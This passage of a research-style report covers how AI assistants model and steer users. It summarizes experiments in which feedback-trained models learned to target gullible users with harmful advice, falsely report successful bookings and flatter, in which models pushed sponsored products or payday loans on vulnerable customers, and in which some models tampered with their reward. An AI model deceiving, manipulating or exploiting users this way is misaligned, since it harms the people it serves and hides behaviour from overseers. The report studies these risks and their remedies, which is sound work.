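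A wrong profile can do more harm than a right one does good. Participants could also mark each post "like" (scored 1), "neutral" (0) or "dislike" (−1). In the second experiment, the AI's generic posts averaged 0.65, its personalized posts 0.68 and its falsely personalized posts 0.46. Being right gained 0.03 and being wrong lost 0.19. The formula for the action threshold then gives:

p* = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.03) ≈ 0.86

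On these numbers, a program designed to get likes should personalize only when the profile is at least 86 per cent likely to be right. One designed to get donations should personalize almost regardless of that probability, because in that experiment a false profile lowered donations by only 0.1 percentage points of the bonus compared with a generic post. The gain of 0.03 was not statistically significant, so the exact threshold means little. But an operator has to choose which response to aim for before deciding how sure of the profile the program must be.

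Most research on advertising has not measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion. In the first study by Meguellati and colleagues, 400 people compared adverts that an AI and human experts had tailored to personality traits. They chose the AI's version 51.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that the AI could match experts at writing tailored adverts, but it doesn't show that tailoring worked, because the study did not include a generic advert for comparison.

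In the second study, with 800 people, the adverts relied on general appeals such as authority, consensus and scarcity, and participants preferred the AI's versions 59.1 per cent of the time. So the AI beat human writers only when it had no information about the reader. The second study's adverts also used images, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Both measured which advert people preferred rather than what they bought.

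### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Unlike a profile, a person's reactions change from sentence to sentence during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use involuntary signs of those reactions. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their stated opinions.

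In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied while reading and answering its last message. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

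Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. Across all four conversations per participant, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 with sensing (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 per cent). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing, on a seven-point scale.

That effect is surprisingly large, equivalent to 9.5 points on Hackenburg's scale from 0 to 100, or about 22 times the effect of personal data. The confidence interval runs from roughly 1 point to 18, so the true effect could be much smaller. Relying on the figure would be unwise until someone repeats the experiment with more people.

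The experiment also can't separate the effect of the signals from the effect of the instruction to adapt. A chatbot told to consider someone's feelings may argue differently even if it can't detect them. With sensing on, 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. Participants may simply have found statements more convincing than questions.

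In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, four researchers judged whether replies were adapted to the person's emotion.

| What the chatbot received | Judgements that the reply was adapted |
|---|---|
| Signals and instruction | 99.6% |
| Instruction only | 15.1% |
| Signals only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

The chatbot evidently needed both the instruction and the heart rate to adapt visibly. But the judges assessed only whether it adapted, not whether it identified the emotion correctly or became more persuasive. A better control for the main experiment would keep the instruction but give the chatbot someone else's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, its knowledge of the user would have contributed nothing.

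After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be due to chance. Sensing did not clearly have less effect on people's opinions after disclosure, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a change. Disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity may also have lowered the ratings. One participant said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with" the signals.

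If the pattern is real, telling people about the sensing made them think less of the chatbot but did not protect their opinions from its influence. The stock-ranking experiment described earlier is consistent with this, because people moved further towards a personalized recommendation even though they rated it no more trustworthy. Asking users whether an assistant is persuasive may therefore be a poor test of whether it has persuaded them.

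### Advice over five days

All these experiments measured the effect of a single conversation or message, whereas an assistant may collect information about a user over years. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire.

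Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, equally so in all three groups. In a test on the last day, personalization did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had none, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

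On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The wording of the chatbot's instructions is a more likely explanation than people disliking a chatbot that seems to know too much about them. On that day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, and it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalize. The heart-rate experiment had the same problem, and any study that switches on personalization by changing a prompt has to deal with it.

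Memory may also have led people to reveal more. People in every group shared more personal details in their messages over the week, and the increase was faster in the memory group, although that group did not describe its conversations as more intimate. This result was also exploratory. If it holds up, users will give a chatbot with memory more information for a better user model without noticing.

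The chatbots in this study gave advice and had no position to promote, so the study can't show whether five days of memory would help an operator steer someone. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they tested only facts people had stated, not traits a model had inferred.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies combined months of memory with an aim that went against the user's interest. The political experiments gave the model an aim, but it had no earlier conversations with the participant to draw on. The chatbot in the advice study had a memory but wasn't given an aim. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* uses personalized text in every persuasive condition, so it can't isolate the effect of personalization.

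Results from single conversations are a poor guide to what would happen over months. In Hackenburg's first study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40 per cent of the 0.43-point gain from personal data also lasts a month, and gains from separate conversations add up, a monthly conversation would eventually raise the gain to 0.43 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.7 points, and a weekly one to about 2.2. But people might grow tired of the assistant or learn to discount its advice, which would shrink the gain. None of these studies measured which of these happens.

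*MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an agent that persuades the same person in recurring conversations over several years. The agent stores what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the person currently seems, which strategies worked, and how the person makes concessions. This combines a persuasion profile with a lasting memory. The stored data includes the person's reactions, the kind of information that helped most in Hackenburg's open models.

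To measure what such a memory adds, researchers could give two groups the same assistant with the same commercial aim, but let it remember only one group. They would need to know which choices were good for each participant, and to check months later whether participants were happy with their choices. Such a trial would expose people to real losses, so they would have to keep the stakes low or compensate participants afterwards. An operator that sells through its own assistant could run much the same comparison on its customers, and would need only sales figures to do it.

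## What changes when the assistant pursues its own objective

An assistant has more reason to influence its user when its reward depends on what the user does later. In the example of the paid help window, the operator earned its money the moment the window opened, so the program gained nothing by changing the user. But an operator may instead count whether people come back, approve of a reply or buy something. The value of an action then has two parts:

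value of an action = reward now + Σₛ p(s | action, user) × later reward from a user in state s

Here s is the user's state after the action, such as trusting, anxious or convinced. The system can now advance its own objective by changing that state. A reaction model estimates the probabilities in the formula, so the system can use it to identify which people are worth changing and how.

### How targeting makes steering pay

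Suppose an operator rewards an assistant for every user who returns the next day, and users normally return with probability 0.5. (The numbers are illustrative.) A steering tactic, such as hinting that people can't cope without the assistant, raises this to 0.82 for the 10 per cent of users who are movable. It irritates the rest, whose probability of returning falls to 0.4. The overall return rate depends on who encounters the tactic:

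- Everyone: 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.44
- Only movable users: 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53

The tactic lowers the return rate when the assistant uses it on everyone, so training on returns would discourage it. But the same training would encourage the tactic if the assistant used a user model to choose which users to target, because the return rate would then rise.

The user model doesn't have to be very accurate. The tactic gains 0.32 with a movable user and loses 0.1 with anyone else, so the assistant benefits on average from using it when the probability that the user is movable exceeds 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.32), or about 0.24. A randomly chosen user has a 0.1 probability of being movable. A cue that is three times as common among movable people as among the rest would raise that to 0.25, just above the threshold.

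The operator's figures would look the same if the assistant had simply become more useful. Most users would have nothing to complain about, because they would never encounter the tactic.

### A model trained on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this kind of targeting in a language model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with prior safety training. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up from the user and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

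At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
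| Advice about trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it at first | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory.

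The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who tested such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no gameable ones.

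The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one version, the profiles said only that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. Telling the two groups apart increased the reward, although nobody had asked for a user model.

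The usual safety measures helped little. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data, even as 75 per cent of the total, improved test scores without greatly reducing the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead.

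These results weaken one argument for personalization. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* accepts that personalization can lead to manipulation, but argues that the risk is manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user. In Williams's experiment, safety training did apply to every user, but the model still learned to make exceptions for a few.

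The strongest objection to the experiment is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They reply that the finding holds if even a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, developed the same harmful behaviours in the simulation. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can lead a model to target vulnerable people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

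### Preferences that the assistant can change

Telling an assistant to serve the user doesn't fully solve the problem if the assistant can change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It's unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instruction.

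Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges events. The reward for an action can then depend on θ, and the action can also change θ.

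In the paper's main example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He initially rates each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer who rates every later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and each exposure is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. An assistant that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him. By Bob's original ratings, the same ten steps would total −1,000.

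Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and each had a serious weakness.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third step |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays from the first step |
| The person at the start | Locks in whatever they wanted then |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that path |
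| The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Can reward clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | May permit only doing nothing |

Relying on the person's initial wishes can also backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

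The mathematics doesn't determine which version of a person should count. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano practice but, after months of encouragement, would hate to give it up. Most people would object to the assistant influencing Bob but might welcome its influence on the child. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers training a model to promote people's wellbeing must choose between what people want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection.

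Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run. But planning only one step ahead can also cause harm. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues give this as one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

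The definition of steering depends on whether an action serves the user's aims, which becomes ambiguous when the assistant has changed those aims. The operator can then truthfully say that the assistant serves the new ones. This problem doesn't arise in every case. A traveller who pays double for a flight because of a hidden sponsorship would probably object both before and after the sale. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

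### Aims that come from the operator

Advertising has given operators of popular chatbots a direct interest in what users do. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in late August. It says that adverts help to fund a free service, and that OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developer fees. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December, after the Cyber Monday sales, the company's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The increase may not last, because the $3 billion rate was a seasonal peak.

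OpenAI selects adverts outside the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). But a language model does read the conversation to nominate adverts, and Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that it interprets what a person wants over several turns. OpenAI therefore uses a kind of user model to sell advertising, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT argues for the advertisers' products. A service funded by adverts still has a reason to bring people back, as in the return-rate example.

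The separation could matter a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

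| How sponsored books appeared | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

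Letting the chatbot argue for sponsored books more than doubled the rate at which participants chose them, whereas listing those books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with search. Results were similar across the five language models tested, each from a different developer. The experiment doesn't show that buyers ended up worse off, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Participants who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than exchange it for a dollar.

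An experiment by Sabour and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, and participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) examined how readily models go along with an operator. It repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant offers two flights on similar schedules, and the system prompt mentions a sponsorship deal with the airline whose flight costs about twice as much. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so 53 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user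 described money troubles, the open models promoted the loans in 95.8 per cent of replies and the OpenAI models in all 200. The loan figures come from a keyword search, which may have counted a few warnings as promotions.

### Whether models aim at vulnerable customers

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an operator's goal leads a model to use information about a customer's weaknesses. In one of their 540 scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The researchers recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when given no goal, then told each model to get the customer to take the other one. With that instruction, one model told the customer to take the voucher because money was tight.

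The nine open models in the study pushed the operator's option in 13.9 per cent of replies when they had no goal and in 54.1 per cent when they had one. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a weakness with customers who said the opposite. Suppose the goal raises the share of replies that exploit a customer's finances from 2 to 20 per cent when money is tight, and from 2 to 10 per cent when it isn't. The targeting effect is then 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points. The open models' actual effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. They did not target people who had nobody to ask, and they were slightly less likely to exploit people who admitted knowing little than people who claimed to know more.

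The instruction in this test named the goal but didn't mention exploiting anyone. Another version of the prompt offered the model 100 points for success and instructed it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The effects rose to 15.8 points for money and 11.6 for anxiety. Both changes were made at once, so it's unclear whether the reward or the reasoning about the customer caused the increase.

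Newer models did not always behave better. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Google model tested, had targeting effects of about 20 points for both weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money worries less than those without, and advised one customer who was short of money against the seat selection it was supposed to sell. All the conversations were synthetic and only one turn long, and two language models judged the replies. The study is strong evidence about what models write in such situations, but it doesn't measure what customers would do.

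An operator can also influence the user model. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that chooses which questions to ask. If the sponsored laptop is unusually light, the assistant can ask about weight but not battery life. An honest recommender unaware of the sponsorship will then suggest the light laptop, even to someone who would have cared more about the battery.

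An agent can end up serving a seller even when its operator doesn't intend it to. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that shop on someone's behalf. GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product every time until the researchers added sponsored placements near the top of the results, after which it did so only 63.3 per cent of the time. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of it from none in 60 attempts to 48.

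### Aims that come from a proxy reward

A company can unintentionally train a harmful tendency into a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, trials with a small number of users had suggested that people liked the new version, but a trial that measures whether users are pleased is unlikely to detect sycophancy.

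OpenAI's update is the best evidence from a real product that feedback training can go wrong in the way Williams and colleagues describe. It supports only part of their result, because the flattery was widespread and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. The update included several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Users can also exploit this kind of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can introduce false information into a model's answers to everyone. The assistant then serves another user's aim, and the operator and developer may not know about it.

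### Goals that a model might acquire

There is much less evidence that a model steers its users towards a goal of its own. Williams and colleagues looked for such a goal by letting a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's profile. It often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful motive.

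The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer. Even if it does, the reasoning justifies behaviour that training had rewarded, so it isn't evidence of an independent goal.

However, the harmful behaviours that Williams and colleagues trained in one setting often appeared in others. They also cite Denison and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating and found that some went on to tamper with their own reward. This happened very rarely, and only after a carefully designed sequence of tasks.

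The larger worry is that a model could acquire a lasting goal and use what it knows about people to get their help or avoid their control. *Language Models Model Us* raised part of this worry when it warned that knowing what someone believes makes deception easier. Models have the capability it describes, but no experiment in this section shows a model using it for a goal that didn't come from an operator or a reward. A single conversation is also poor evidence of where an aim came from. The open models that Jiang and colleagues tested sometimes pushed an option, and occasionally exploited a customer's situation, even when the prompt contained no goal.

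### Whether markets and users limit steering

Companies have reasons not to steer people. Customers who feel cheated can leave, rivals can advertise their honesty, and users can learn to distrust a chatbot's recommendations. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is evidence of this pressure, since complaints helped to bring it about within days. But those complaints were about flattery that many people could see. If the update had flattered only 2 per cent of users, most people would have had nothing to report.

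The eBook experiment gives a rough estimate of how strong the deterrent would have to be. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with neutral placement. The share who noticed any bias rose from about 10 per cent to 22 per cent. On these figures, persuasion pays unless each extra person who notices costs the shop more than about 2.7 sponsored sales.

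A shop that depends on regular customers could lose more than that if people who noticed stopped coming. But when Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book after facing a persuasive chatbot fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. People who had used any of the chatbots were also more satisfied than people who had used search, so ratings would not have warned other customers.

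People resist more when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew it was AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Steering users can therefore damage an operator's reputation, but people first need information that the operator has good reason to withhold.

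The warning in the eBook experiment had no significant effect on what people chose. It disclosed that the chatbot would promote some products but didn't include the chatbot's instructions, which may explain the difference. People may also be more careful about their political opinions than about a free book.

Without such information, people have to recognise steering for themselves. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. Participants readily spotted false authority and intrusive questions, but they often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. Experience may not help much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as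 other people.

Users who are already suspicious can protect themselves better. When Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1 per cent for the open models and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models. The assistant in that test already had the details of the cheaper flight, so the table only had to show the prices side by side. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites and better knowledge of AI to limit overpriced recommendations, but not the promotion of harmful products. Someone desperate for cash may not ask for a table, and a table that compares only payday lenders would still lead to a payday loan.

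Competition between AI developers has mixed effects. Jiang and colleagues show that a developer can build a model that almost never pushes an operator's option against the customer's interest, and a careful business might choose that model to protect its reputation. But the operator chooses which model to deploy, and customers usually can't see which one it is. A business that wants customers to accept vouchers instead of refunds can pick one of the other fourteen models in the study.

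## Inspecting user models and limiting their use for steering

Customers usually can't see which model a business has deployed or what it is rewarded for, but a designer could at least show them what the program has inferred about them. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has long worked on user models that people can inspect this way, which she calls scrutable. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* (2005) describes scrutability as a person's ability to question their user model to understand what the system does. In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, Kay describes a format that lets an interface explain the contents of someone's user model, where the information came from and how the program interpreted it.

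### Letting people see and correct the model

Tutor3, a teaching program from the same university, also shows what each belief changed. According to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, the program asks students a few questions, such as whether they are learning the material or revising it, and adds or removes passages based on their answers. A link at the bottom of each adapted page opens a copy with the added passages in green and the removed ones in red.

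Of the 113 students who registered for a trial of the first version, only 29 per cent explored the adaptation, and 27 per cent of those, about nine people, checked what the program had included or left out. When five people tested the redesigned Tutor3, three needed help to find the link to the explanation, one found it alone, and a browser fault opened the explanation for the fifth. Most of the five understood the colours once they reached the explanation.

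*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The dashboard displays the chatbot's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users can pin an estimate at 100 or 0 per cent and have the chatbot answer again.

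The estimates come from probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained on the chatbot's activations during thousands of synthetic conversations. On synthetic conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. To change an estimate, the program shifts the activations:

new activations = old activations + N × v

Here v is a direction that a second set of probes associates with the chosen attribute, and N is the strength of the push. The researchers tested this on 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 matched the altered replies to the right kind of user for at least 93 per cent of the questions.

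Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, 78 per cent of the estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves, a much lower share than on synthetic conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

The controls exposed behaviour that nobody could have found by reading a single reply. When one participant who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after telling the chatbot they were male. In the researchers' own test, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they lowered the user's status, it claimed there were no direct flights. Participants strongly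 wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average), although five called the experience uncomfortable.

People can also correct a model of their long-term aims. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, which groups screenshots into actions, recurring activities and finally "strivings", such as keeping up ties with family abroad. Users can rewrite, move, merge or delete entries, and later inferences are not allowed to override their corrections. In one case, Tempo had interpreted a researcher's messages about paperwork as an effort to build a professional community. When the researcher deleted that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two aims it had inferred into one.

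Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week and rated 80 per cent of its strivings at least +1 for accuracy, on a scale from −3 to +3. When they saw the full chain from screenshot to striving, 93 per cent found the system transparent enough, compared with 43 per cent when they saw only strivings and raw screenshots. The two views contained different strivings, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

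Some participants accepted a striving without checking the evidence because it flattered them. Others knew a striving was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was. One participant said a version of Tempo described them in words they would never have used but "should consider using in the future". They may have discovered something about themselves, or they may have been adopting the system's guess, as people in the Lumière study adopted goals that the experts had wrongly guessed. If the user then edited the model to match, Tempo would treat the adopted goal as a correction and protect it.

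### Whether seeing a belief shows how it was used

Suppose the paid and unpaid help windows from the earlier example both had dashboards. When the user paused, both would correctly show a 0.43 probability that the user needed help. Neither would show the utilities, which the payment changed.

With controls like TalkTuner's, a user could learn more by lowering the estimate step by step and noting when the window stopped opening. This would happen at 0.5 for the unpaid program and 0.25 for the paid one. By the formula for the action threshold, 0.25 means the program treats wanted help as three times as good as an unwanted window is bad. The user would then know that the program's values were unusual, but not why, because a designer who sincerely thought interruptions were harmless could have chosen the same threshold.

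This test gives less clear results in a language model. TalkTuner uses one set of probes for its display and another to alter replies, because the display probes were worse at changing behaviour. Chen and colleagues also assume that the four attributes are independent, but in the Belief Self-Distillation experiments, editing one belief often changed others. If the chatbot suggests a shorter Maldives trip after its estimate of the user's income is edited, the cause may be that estimate or another belief that changed with it.

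An interface can instead tell users how they are being influenced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested one that names and explains manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and found that these disclosures can reduce manipulative influence. It also sorted participants' 1,927 turns into 16 kinds of response and pushback. The result is more encouraging than that of the heart-rate experiment, where telling people about the sensing did not clearly protect their opinions. Timing may matter, since a general notice leaves people to recognise each tactic themselves. An outside interface would also have more trouble identifying incentives than tactics, because a sponsorship deal may not be visible in the text.

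### Making the user's payoff the program's own

If the trouble lies in the utilities, a designer can try to make them the user's by construction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this with what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot both act, and both receive the same payoff:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with a prior over θ and has to learn from the person's actions. Because they share the payoff, the person has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn.

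Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a traveller wants the cheap flight and 0.4 that they want the fast one. The right flight is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 from that value. Booking the cheap flight immediately is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 9, so the assistant asks.

Now suppose an airline pays 12 for each booking of the fast flight, and the assistant counts that money in its score. Booking the fast flight immediately scores 4 + 12 = 16. Even if the traveller said they wanted the cheap flight, booking the cheap flight would score 10 and booking the fast one would score 12. The answer can't change the booking, so the assistant has no reason to ask. In an assistance game between the traveller and the assistant, the assistant would not count the airline's payment.

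Steering can return if the assistant works for more than one party. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different payoffs and maximizes the sum of those payoffs. If the airline counts as one of them, the traveller who wants the cheap flight gets the fast one. The airline also has a reason to exaggerate. If the booking were really worth 8 to it, the assistant should choose the cheap flight, but if the airline claimed 12, the assistant would choose the fast one. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far it helps to make people demonstrate their preferences through choices that leave them worse off if they misrepresent those preferences. The mathematics still doesn't determine whether an operator should count as a party at all.

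A shared payoff also doesn't guarantee correct inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole way of behaving, because that determines how likely the action was. A program that treats a click it prompted as a free choice will pursue the wrong goal. The original game also assumes that θ stays fixed, but a person's wishes may change.

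### Penalizing changes to the person

Another proposal accepts that the operator will reward engagement, but adds terms that make it expensive to change the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, score each item a person picks from the recommendations three times:

score = value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

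"Natural" preferences are the ones the person would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two extra terms count. In the illustration below, both are 1.

| What the program recommends | Current preferences | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, until the user comes to like it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Cooking, which the user already liked | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

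Engagement alone favours outrage, but the full score favours cooking.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained two recommenders to plan ahead, one with the extra terms and one without.

| Total value of the items chosen, judged by | Engagement only | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
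| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

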